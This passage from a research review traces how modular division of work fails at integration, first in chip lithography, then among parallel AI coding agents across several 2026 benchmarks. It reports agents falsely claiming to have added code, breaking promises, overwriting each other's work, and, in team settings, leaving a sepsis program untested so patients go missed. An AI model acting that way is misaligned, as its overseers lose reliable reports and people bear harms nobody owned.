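The equations were right, but the values put into them changed. Lens makers raised NA to about 0.43, chip makers learned to work with less depth of focus, and better chemicals helped bring k₁ below 0.5 in laboratories. With k₁ at 0.5, the same wavelength gives 0.28 microns. Light-based machines still dominated in 1994, although IBM alone had spent more than $1 billion on X-ray lithography, so firms can lose money by preparing for a change that doesn't happen as well as by missing a real one.

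Ernst also had difficulty predicting which firms would benefit. From interviews in 2002 and 2003 with 60 companies and 15 research institutions involved in chip design, he concluded that growing complexity was shifting power towards firms that combined design with manufacturing or knowledge of whole systems. He expected specialist chip designers to struggle, along with foundries, the factories that make chips for them. But the foundry TSMC has since become the leading maker of advanced chips, so closer dependencies between design and manufacturing did not require one firm to do both.

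It is easier to detect that dependencies have changed than to predict which firms will succeed. Kasper's engineers could have varied the gap slightly and measured the effect on the printed pattern without knowing anything about Canon's prospects. A dependency matrix based on interviews might not have helped, because the same engineers would have filled it in from their experience with contact aligners. The car maker found its problem by testing a real bonnet on a car with the engine running.

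The theory itself needs a similar test. Henderson and Clark chose the aligner industry partly because it offered several examples of architectural innovation, and they classified its products after the winners were known. In Colfer and Baldwin's review, nine of the ten industry studies describe incumbents whose organizations no longer fitted the product after its architecture changed, but that sample probably favours industries that changed. In a stronger test, engineers would record which dependencies a new product changes before anyone knows its sales, and researchers would then check whether incumbents lose more market share when more dependencies change.

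## How work divided among AI agents fails at integration

Aligner makers had years to notice that their product's dependencies had changed. When several AI agents work on one program, one agent can change the program's dependencies within minutes, while the others still work from the old version.

Typically, an orchestrating agent reads the whole job, splits it into parts and writes a brief for each subagent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes a team in which a manager explores the existing code, divides the job into eight tasks and hands each one to a coding agent. Each agent has its own context, which is the text its language model uses to choose the next step. An agent cannot see the others' reasoning or conversations, so its information about their work comes only from its brief, messages and files they have saved. In some systems the agents also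 work on separate copies of the code, and a program or another agent merges the copies at the end.

### Two changes that work alone but not together

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example with a service that keeps prices in a database. Agent A has to add a cache, which stores prices the program has already looked up. It also changes the existing function for updating a price so that the function deletes the old copy from the cache. Agent B has to let users change many prices at once. It starts from the original code, which has no cache, and writes the new prices straight to the database. After the merge, this can happen:

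| Step | Price in the database | Price in the cache | Price returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | – | – |
| Someone looks up the price | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A bulk update sets the price to 80 | 80 | 100 | – |
| Someone looks up the price again | 80 | 100 | 100 |

Each change works on its own, and version-control software merges them without reporting a conflict because the agents edited different lines. The combined program returns an old price because A's cache relies on an invariant (a rule that must always hold): any code that changes a price must also clear the cached copy. B could not have known this rule. A dependency matrix of the original code would not have shown it, because the rule did not exist until A added the cache.

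To measure such failures, Xia and colleagues run the same tests on A's change alone, on B's change alone and on the two together. They then count

interference = number of tests that fail with both changes but pass with each change alone

If test 4 fails with A's change alone, and tests 4, 7 and 9 fail with both changes, the interference is two, from tests 7 and 9. This count is valid only if every run uses the same tests. At first, the researchers ran only a task's own tests on each separate change, but ran both tasks' tests on the merged code. If B's change alone broke one of A's tests, the failure first appeared after the merge and looked like interference.

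The STALE benchmark includes 36 tasks based on 12 helper functions in Django, a framework for building websites. A script renames a helper, adds an argument that callers must supply, or changes the type of result it returns. Without seeing this change, an agent using GPT-5.5 writes code that calls the helper. The merged code showed interference in 105 of 108 runs (97%). When the agent received a message describing the change, 89 of 108 runs (82%) recovered. In a simpler experiment with invented helpers, a message of about 130 tokens (words or parts of words) reduced average interference from 2.50 failed tests to 0.04.

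The agents could therefore usually do the work once they had the missing information. But the message described a finished change completely and accurately, whereas an agent working at the same time could only have described its plans or a partial draft.

### Why old pull requests show almost no interference

Xia and colleagues also looked for interference in 417 pairs of Django pull requests, which are changes that developers propose for others to review and merge. Agents worked on the two tasks in each pair separately, and only one of 834 runs showed interference. This does not mean that the problem is rare, for three reasons:

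- Developers and reviewers may already have made the changes compatible before merging them.
- The researchers kept only 417 of 4,262 candidate pairs. They dropped every pair whose original changes conflicted in the text, and others in which one change already built on the other.
- Developers wrote the tests for one pull request at a time, so the tests may never use the two changes together. A test written for the price cache, for instance, would have no reason to call a bulk update that did not yet exist.

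The 97% does not show how common the problem is either, because the script deliberately broke a helper that the agent had to use. Xia and colleagues say that estimating how often it happens would require records of what parallel agents produced before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

### Two agents compared with one

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much is lost when two agents share a job that one could do. In each of 652 tasks, two agents add one feature each to the same open-source program. For each program, the researchers wrote code containing all the features to show that they were compatible, but the features often require edits in the same places. The agents work on separate copies and can send each other messages. A task counts as solved only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. Agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 25% of the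 tasks, about half the rate of one agent that built both features.

Coding ability does not explain the gap. In a version of the paper published in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that the best models failed as a pair about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone. Pairs of human developers working under the same constraints solved nine in ten tasks, compared with three in ten for agents on the same tasks.

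The gap was smaller in tests of GPT-5.5 that the benchmark's website, CooperBench (2026), published in May:

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent builds both features | 362 of 652 (56%) | 3 min 50 s |
| Two equal agents exchange code through version control | 329 of 645 (51%) | 3 min 26 s |
| A lead and a member share a task list and notes, and the lead merges the code | 390 of 636 (61%) | 4 min 23 s |

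The agents in the second row could exchange code as well as messages, so better models may not be the only reason for the smaller gap. Exchanging code also caused a new kind of failure. In 32% of pairs, the two agents pulled in each other's work and submitted identical code with only one of the features. When two equal agents' changes conflicted, the evaluation used only the first agent's code, so the second feature was missing. In 72% of the failures, the code was too broken for any test to run. The lead avoided many of these failures by combining the code and rerunning the tests, but this took about two minutes after the other agent had finished.

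In a smaller comparison of 50 tasks with different agent software, CooperBench (2026) reported success rates of 56% for one agent, 42% for two equal agents and 58% for a team of a lead and a member. The difference between the single agent and the team with a lead could be due to chance.

*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks as faulty because the tests did not match the instructions, the instructions were ambiguous, or the two features were incompatible. In one case, a parameter is named "compress" in the instructions but "compression" in the tests. On 47 of the remaining tasks, a single agent using Claude Opus 4.6 solved 26 and two equal agents solved 13, so the loss of about half appeared again with a later model and without the faulty tasks. Two equal agents solved 28 when they used Relic, a system that turns lessons from earlier failures into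 binding rules for work such as reviewing and merging code.

Teams sometimes do better than a single agent. On ten longer software projects, Du and colleagues found that teams of eight agents completed 16.0% of the groups of requirements, while a single agent completed 8.2%. But the teams used about 13 times as many tokens, so the comparison does not show what one agent could have achieved with the same number.

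### Does communication help, and what does it cost?

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) varied what two agents knew about each other. Their benchmark, ParallACT, contains 155 pairs of requests that different developers might make independently. In the 85 contradictory pairs, both requests change the same code, and combining two separate solutions fails, although a single solution can satisfy both requests. For example, one agent rewrites the function that checks whether a variable name is valid, while the other gives that function an option to accept names containing dots. In the other 70 pairs, which are complementary, the two agents' code must work together through a shared interface.

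The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. Token use is relative to that of one agent that receives both requests.

| Arrangement | Contradictory: solved | Cost | Complementary: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| One agent that gives each request to a subagent | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 |
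| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Two at once, aware of each other but without messages | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Two at once, with the best messaging system | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
| Two at once, with messages and each other's request | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

Agents using the best messaging system solved twice as many contradictory pairs as agents unaware of each other, but about half as many as a single agent, and they used more than twice as many tokens as the single agent. Six combinations of agent software and open-weight models showed the same pattern. On average, one agent solved 60% of these pairs, two unaware agents solved 19%, and two agents with the best messaging system solved 28%.

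The arrangement with an orchestrator and subagents lost much less, at least with Claude Opus 4.8. The orchestrator had read both requests before it wrote the briefs, so it could warn each subagent about the other's work. With the open-weight models, the arrangement lost more, falling from 60% to 46% on contradictory pairs and from 72% to 59% on complementary ones.

The agents usually discussed the right thing, the shared code, which came up in 88% of conversations about contradictory pairs. In 59% they reached a concrete agreement. But they left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before their first edit. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents checked for messages mainly at the start and end of their work. Some runs failed even after the agents had agreed on a correct design, for instance because each left the merging to the other.

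Agents' work can fail to integrate even when their messages arrive promptly. In CooperBench, each agent received the other's messages at its next step, and agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication. Communication reduced conflicts between edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues explain that agents often agreed on where each would edit but not on what the code should do. In one failed task, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed which parameter values to use.

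Khatua and colleagues also read the records of 50 failed runs to find out why coordination failed. In 42% of them, one agent clearly described its work, but the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in 26% the agents did not exchange the necessary information, for instance because one left a direct question unanswered. These shares are rough because they come from only 50 runs, classified by hand.

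In ParallACT, agents who knew each other's requests solved 61% of task pairs when they decided who would edit the disputed code, and 29% when they did not. Part of this difference may arise because agents can agree on this more easily when the tasks are simpler.

### Problems that no agent takes as its own

Integration also means checking that the finished product works as intended. Srinivasan and colleagues asked single agents and teams to build a program that selects which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. To catch 95% of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, the program must treat at least 27 people, for an average cost of at least $1,445. No program can meet both goals,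 so the agents have to decide which one matters more.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs, or about 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and one point with Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five on another job, writing a program that recommends news articles, so a model's general ability does not predict how well it will work in a team.

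Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 3.9 points. This result is a correlation, and a language model judged the agents' behaviour from the transcripts. On the news program, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

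Tests that changed who was responsible give more direct evidence. When the manager made one coding agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and let it change any file, teams scored 26.4 points higher on average, although the effect was uneven for two of the models. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review one another's work.

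The same study provides some evidence outside coding. Teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with ethically doubtful things, such as evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored lower on ethics than those of a single agent, and giving an independent agent authority over ethics removed the gap. The gap was smaller with most of the other models. A language model did the scoring, and the scores do not measure whether the parts of a proposal fitted together.

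Mediratta and colleagues mention research on maze puzzles in which models that did well alone did not necessarily do well together. They also note that collaborative writing and open-ended research have no tests that reliably show whether joint work is correct. If one agent changes a definition in a report while another writes a chapter using the old one, no program will report an error. Such failures may be as common in writing and research as in coding, but they are much harder to count.

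### Six ways in which integration fails

In 2025, Cemri, Pan and colleagues published an early classification, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* According to Mediratta and colleagues, it lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and the checking of results. These groups help developers find the stage at which a system failed. The table below instead sorts integration failures by what happens to the dependency between two agents' work, and compares them with similar cases in human organizations.

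| Mechanism | Example with AI agents | Similar case among people |
|---|---|---|
| Stale interface: an agent uses an interface that another has changed | Code calls a Django helper by its old name | A new way of packing text forces changes in every module of Parnas's index program |
| Broken invariant: an agent breaks a rule that another's work relies on | A bulk price update bypasses the cache | Faster signals in one part of the Itanium upset timing in another |
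| Incompatible assumptions: agents fill the same gap in the instructions differently | One function returns a list, but its caller expects a dictionary | A supplier misunderstands Chrysler's specifications for windscreen wipers |
| Duplicated work: two agents build the same thing | Both agents write code that names a network device | – |
| Deadlock: each agent waits for the other | Each agent leaves the merging to the other | – |
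| Unowned integration: no agent is responsible for the whole | No agent tests the complete sepsis program | Few engineers at GCA are responsible for interactions between components |

In ParallACT's network-device example, one agent had to produce a device's hardware name, and the other had to choose software names based on it. The second agent did not know about the first, so it produced the hardware name itself. Their edits conflicted, and keeping both would have listed the device twice.

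Complete deadlock, in which both agents stop and wait, is hard to find in these studies. In CooperBench, an agent that got no answer to a question kept working, and the two agents then built on potentially incompatible assumptions. Leaving a decision unmade therefore tends to produce code that doesn't fit together.

These mechanisms can overlap. The price cache error came from a broken invariant, but an agent responsible for testing the whole service might have caught it.

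### What the organizational models predict

The organizational models predict well where failures occur. Stale interfaces, broken invariants and incompatible assumptions all involve dependencies cut by the division of work, and the first two are hard to prevent if whoever writes the briefs can't see the dependency. STALE comes close to a controlled test of mirroring, which studies of human organizations could rarely provide. Xia and colleagues kept the task the same and added a message exactly where the work had a dependency, and most of the failures disappeared.

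Agents that judge their work by their own tests also resemble the units in Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulations, which judged changes by their own payoff. In 58% of the failures on contradictory pairs in ParallACT, both agents' solutions passed their own tests, but no way of combining them passed both sets. The simulated units repeatedly undid each other's changes, which agents cannot do if they work once and hand in their code. But when Mediratta and colleagues gave each agent two turns on the same code, some agents removed each other's lines and then restored their own.

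Conway's count of communication lines is less useful for estimating how fast the problem grows. On 46 CooperBench tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Three agents form three pairs, and four form six. If every pair had to coordinate successfully, each with an independent probability of 0.686, the success rates would be 0.686³, or 32%, and 0.686⁶, or 10%. The actual rate fell more slowly, by roughly a third with each additional agent.

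Duplicated work does not occur in the models, because a partition assigns each decision to exactly one unit. The models have only a distant counterpart to deadlock. In Marengo and Dosi's version of the booking site, the programmers got stuck because neither could improve the site alone. The agents in ParallACT, however, could have merged their code but left it to each other.

Some failures seem to depend on how language models behave. In CooperBench, an agent reported that it had added a check to the code, but the check was missing after the merge. In ParallACT, showing agents the history of earlier edits made them more likely to overwrite each other's work. The share of turns in which an agent deleted at least half of what the other had just added rose from 15% to 30%. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook each other's edits for failed attempts at their own task.

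People also break promises and ignore messages. But human pairs did far better than agents on the same CooperBench tasks with the features divided in the same way, so the dependencies and the partition cannot explain the difference. The organizational models leave out such differences between workers because they compare ways of dividing work among units that all follow the same rules.

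## Choosing how to divide work among AI agents

Developers can decide which dependencies run between agents, even though they can't make agents keep every promise. In *When Parallelism Pays Off*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026) use a dependency graph to decide this. Their program, Co-Coder, plans a software project file by file, groups the files by their dependencies, and gives each group to one agent.

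### Weighing time against cut dependencies

In Co-Coder's graph, each file i has a weight w_i, the time an agent needs to write it. Each dependency between files i and j has a weight c_ij, the cost of passing on the necessary information if different agents write the two files. A partition P has the total cost

T(P) = W(P) + α × C(P)

W(P) is the length of the critical path, the slowest chain of files that agents must write one after another, either because one file depends on the other or because the same agent writes both. C(P) is the total weight of the cut dependencies, and α sets how much communication counts compared with time.

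Suppose a program for a lending library has four files:

- Catalogue takes four minutes and depends on nothing.
- Search takes six minutes and depends on Catalogue (weight 1).
- Loans takes five minutes and depends on Catalogue (weight 2).
- Fines takes three minutes and depends on Loans (weight 4).

With α = 1, five ways of dividing the work compare as follows:

| Division | W | C | T |
|---|---|---|---|
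| One agent writes everything | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Search; the other three files | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Catalogue and Search; Loans and Fines | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Catalogue and Fines; Search and Loans | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Four agents with one file each | 12 | 7 | 19 |

No division takes less than 12 minutes, because Catalogue, Loans and Fines have to be done one after another. Four agents are therefore no faster than two with well-chosen files, and they cut every dependency. Two agents with the wrong files do worse than one agent. If α is greater than six, a single agent is best.

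Co-Coder does not calculate T for every possible partition. It takes these steps instead:

1. A language model reads the requirements and writes a blueprint, which lists the functions each file will define and the other files it will use.
2. Co-Coder sets hub files apart. A file that more than 40% of the others depend on gets its own agent. Files that themselves depend on more than 40% of the others all go to one agent.
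3. A clustering algorithm groups the remaining files. Co-Coder then takes out some files that an agent could write at the same time as others in their group.
4. A scheduler releases each file as soon as the files it depends on are finished.
5. A lead agent runs the tests and sends each failure to the agent responsible for the file.

Thebeau likewise removed the elevator parts that were linked to almost everything before grouping the rest. The hub rule is only a rule of thumb. In the library program, it would give Catalogue its own agent, because two of the three other files depend on Catalogue. With Loans and Fines together and Search separate, T is then 15, two more than for the best division. The rule makes more sense in a large project, where the files that use a hub belong to many groups and most of those dependencies will cross a boundary anyway.

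### What Co-Coder gained

Yang and colleagues tested four methods on 28 Python projects, ten from the benchmark DevEval with about three files each and 18 from CodeProjectEval with about 12 each. All four methods used the model GPT-5 mini and the same blueprints. In Agent Teams, a mode of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, a lead agent starts other agents, which can message one another.

| Method | DevEval: tests passed | Time | Cost | CodeProjectEval: tests passed | Time | Cost |
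|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, working in sequence | 56.8% | 800 s | $0.25 | 20.1% | 2,756 s | $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 57.7% | 806 s | $0.36 | 23.3% | 1,771 s | $1.65 |
| Claude Code with Agent Teams | 54.1% | 536 s | $0.23 | 16.3% | 680 s | $0.38 |
| Co-Coder | 68.1% | 442 s | $0.18 | 34.1% | 1,315 s | $0.67 |

On the larger projects, Co-Coder was 2.10 times as fast as the single agent and 35% cheaper. Splitting the work file by file raised the cost by 60% and the share of tests passed by about three percentage points. The file-by-file agents often broke the planned interfaces, even though they had them in the blueprint. Agent Teams was fast and cheap but passed the fewest tests, though it might have done better with one of Anthropic's own models.

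The gain over a single agent tended to be larger in projects with more dependencies per file (correlation 0.65 across 16 projects), as expected if the partition matters. But Yang and colleagues did not test the partition and the schedule separately. Two of the ten small projects account for about three quarters of the average gain on DevEval. In one of these, TextCNN, no cluster had more than one file, so the division was almost the same as one agent per file. Co-Coder still passed 5.0 of the ten tests on average, compared with 2.7 for the file-by-file method. That difference must come mainly from the schedule, the repairs or chance.

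### Settling in advance who changes what

Even a good division of work leaves some dependencies between agents. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, handles these by scheduling. A planner receives a list of the files each agent will edit and the interfaces each agent relies on. It prevents agents working at the same time from editing the same files, and merges changes to an interface before the work of other agents that use it.

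Muku's benchmark, NP-Bench, tests this plan against no coordination and against a warning that a teammate may be editing a file. In one test, an agent replaces an invoice's amount in dollars with a new field in cents, while another writes code that adds up invoices. Their changes merge without a conflict, but the program breaks unless the second agent uses the new field. With Claude Opus 4.8, all 15 runs with the plan succeeded, and none succeeded with the warning or without coordination. The plan also worked in all five runs with GPT-5-Codex and in three of five with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

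The merge order probably contributed little to these results, because merging the new field first does not correct code that another agent has already written for the old one. But the plan also described the new field exactly, while the warning gave no details. In STALE, too, a short description of the change prevented most failures. Muku's scripted simulations provide better evidence about timing. In them, a warning worked as well as the plan when one agent started after the other, but came too late when both worked at once.

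Muku wrote the lists of files by hand, but *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) describes a system in which a language model can write them. Each agent has a declaration, written before it starts, that lists what it will certainly change and what it might have to change. A program with fixed rules then runs compatible jobs in parallel and overlapping ones in sequence. A strict version of the system reserves everything in the declaration, while a selective version reserves only the certain changes and checks for overlap again when an agent attempts one of the possible ones.

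In a second paper with the same main title, Nikolaev tested both versions on 30 pairs of features from CooperBench, with three runs per pair. The benchmark labels half of these pairs as conflicting and half as clean.

| Arrangement | All pairs solved | Conflicting pairs | Clean pairs | Runs put in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents at once | 23.3% | 6.7% | 40.0% | 0% |
| Strict declarations | 50.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 96.7% |
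| Selective declarations | 22.2% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 40.0% |
| Always one after the other | 50.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 100% |

Strict declarations doubled the success rate, but only because they put almost every pair in sequence. Running every pair in sequence worked equally well, at about a quarter of the cost once planning is included. Clean pairs did no better in sequence than in parallel, so making them wait had no benefit.

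The selective version failed mainly because the declarations were incomplete. It blocked 46 of 90 runs because an agent tried to edit code outside its declaration. In 45 of the 46, the planning model had named the right file but not the part that the agent needed to change. Broader declarations would leave out fewer necessary changes, but they overlap even when the agents' work does not.

### When is it worth dividing the work?

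Agents that work one after another avoid colliding but save no time, so the division needs another justification. The usual one is that a fresh agent has less context to deal with. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh this benefit against the information that each handoff loses. They measure loss as the negative natural logarithm of the probability of success, so the losses of successive steps add up. Suppose every step adds k tokens of context, each token raises the loss of a step by λ, and each handoff costs h. If every agent does m steps, the part of the loss per step that depends on m is roughly

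λkm/2 + h/m

Agents that do more steps carry more context, which raises the first term, but they need fewer handoffs, which lowers the second. The sum is smallest at

m = √(2h/(λk))

In Anchan and Sen's example, an agent checks a ledger in which each transaction adds 400 tokens. With λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02, each agent should handle about 4.5 transactions. If context did not affect accuracy, λ would be zero and one agent should do everything.

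Anchan and Sen tested the idea with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. Its failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with over 36,000. A single agent reached the right final balance in 49% of cases with 20 transactions, 4% with 50 and 0% with 100. Chains of agents that handled five transactions each did so in 64%, 18% and 10% of cases. Their own model had predicted that chains would do better from ten transactions onward, but they tested no ledgers shorter than 20, so the test does not show at what lengths a single agent is better.

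Context does not always do this much harm. The same model's arithmetic did not get measurably worse when up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text preceded the problem. Muku also found that a frontier model and a small one could pick the right fact out of 100,000 tokens. The ledger task is harder because every transaction changes a running balance and some refer back to earlier ones.

Handoffs may lose more when agents gather information. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, estimates how many findings get from subagents to the agent that writes the final answer. In records of research agents, the chance that an agent used a source fell with the number b of sources in its context, roughly as b^(−0.34). Dividing the findings among subagents with smaller contexts does not reduce this loss. With 100 findings, one agent keeps 100^(−0.34), or 21% of them. If ten subagents summarize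 ten findings each, they keep 10^(−0.34), or 46%, and the top agent keeps 46% of what it receives from them, which again comes to 21%.

The extra summaries and briefs add to that loss, and He estimates that adding a level keeps only 54% of what a single agent would have kept. This estimate is probably too low, because He counted a search result as lost if the agent did not mention it in its next turn, even if the result was useless.

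An extra level can still help, because the top agent reads ten summaries instead of 100 findings. If 2% of the items it reads are wrong, the chance that all of them are right rises from 13% to 82%, assuming a summary is no more likely to be wrong than a finding. A single agent's token bill also grows faster than the number of findings. With more than about 400 findings, He calculates that two levels deliver more than a single agent for the same spending.

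In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) study how the steps of a task depend on each other. A step depends on an earlier one if the agent would do it clearly worse without the earlier step in its context. A bridge is a dependency whose removal splits the network of steps in two. Since only one dependency connects the two sides, a subagent can take over one side with little information about the other. Their system, SAIGE, starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge. The table shows scores with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

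| Benchmark | One agent | Three other multi-agent methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 |
| NL2Repo (writing whole programs) | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 |
| Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 |

Dividing the work helped with research and everyday tasks but not with coding tasks, which have fewer bridges. Results with GPT-5.6 Luna were similar. On the everyday tasks, SAIGE scored highest with a limit of four agents, and its score fell to 64.0 with a limit of six. These tasks have an average of 2.82 bridges, and cutting every bridge leaves an average of 3.82 parts.

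Co-Coder, by contrast, scored 14 percentage points higher than a single agent at writing whole programs. Yang and colleagues used a weaker model, which may have benefited more from a smaller context, and their scheduler controlled the order of the files. Nobody has compared the two systems on the same projects.

Kim and colleagues' *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) examined the question on a larger scale, testing 180 configurations of agents, according to He. Anchan and Sen report that adding agents improved performance on some kinds of task but lowered it by up to 70% on sequential planning. Kim and colleagues' formula for predicting these effects explained only about 37% of the variation, so it is a rough guide at best for any particular job.

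### A million steps with one agent each

A system called MAKER succeeded on a strictly sequential task by dividing it as finely as possible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes how it solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

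Each agent made one move. It received the general strategy, the positions of all the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. For every move, MAKER collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If each answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree, the vote fails with probability

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^3)

At p = 0.999, that is about one in a billion. If errors are independent, the whole solution then succeeds 99.9% of the time, whereas without voting it would almost certainly fail. MAKER made every move correctly using the small model GPT-4.1 mini.

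Every move depends on the one before it, so the division cut more than a million dependencies. Cutting them did no harm because the positions of 20 disks fit in a short message and contain everything the next agent needs to know about earlier moves. In Anchan and Sen's model, even with perfect votes, a 90% chance of finishing requires that no more than about one run in ten million fail at each handoff. At the loss of 0.02 per handoff in their ledger example, the chance of success after only 1,000 handoffs would be about two in a billion.

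Meyerson and colleagues also knew the dependencies in advance and supplied the strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out. No two agents worked on different moves at the same time. Voting was easy because each answer was short enough to compare exactly with the others, whereas two correct versions of a computer program may share hardly any lines. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how to find such a division automatically. Their result shows that very small units can work when the interface between them is complete, but few large jobs have such an interface.

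### Does the advice to err toward integration carry over?

Ethiraj and Levinthal's advice to prefer fewer, larger units was based on simulations in which small units kept undoing one another's changes. Agents rarely do that, but false boundaries seem to hurt them for other reasons. On the everyday tasks, Yuan and colleagues compared the bridges that multi-agent systems predicted with the real ones. Scores relative to token use were more closely related to avoiding false bridges than to finding all the real ones. They explain that a subagent behind a false bridge may wait for information that never arrives. The result is only a correlation on one benchmark, but it suggests that an unnecessary boundary does more harm than a missing one, as in the simulations.

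Much of the harm comes from agents working at the same time. In both Nikolaev's study and ParallACT's tests on contradictory pairs, two agents did far better when they took turns than when they worked at the same time without coordination. A developer who is unsure which parts of a job depend on each other can therefore still divide it if the agents take turns. This gives up the gain in speed but keeps each agent's context short.

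Limited context is the main reason not to follow the advice all the way to a single unit. Large units in the 2004 model judged changes as accurately as small ones, whereas the ledger agent became unreliable as its context grew. Tightly connected work should therefore stay with one agent until the context starts to cause errors. The best place for a handoff is then where a short note can hold everything the next agent needs.

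The low price of adding agents is a weak reason to use more of them, since assigning one agent to each file cost more than Co-Coder on both benchmarks and passed fewer tests. The speed of rerunning agents matters more, because a developer can give the same job to one agent and to a team and keep the better result. A car maker could hardly do this with a new car. The comparison works only for jobs with tests that check how the parts work together.

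Since the dependency graph is usually a language model's guess, revising the division during the work also helps. When Yuan and colleagues made SAIGE fix its division before starting, its score on the everyday tasks fell from 71.8 to 68.9, though its score on research reports hardly changed. An orchestrator could start with one agent and hand over a part only after finding that it has little connection to the rest. Of the 7,244 coding sessions He examined, 7.8% used subagents. The main agent mostly started them in the first few rounds, before it had learned much about the job, and was slightly less likely to start them as its context filled up.
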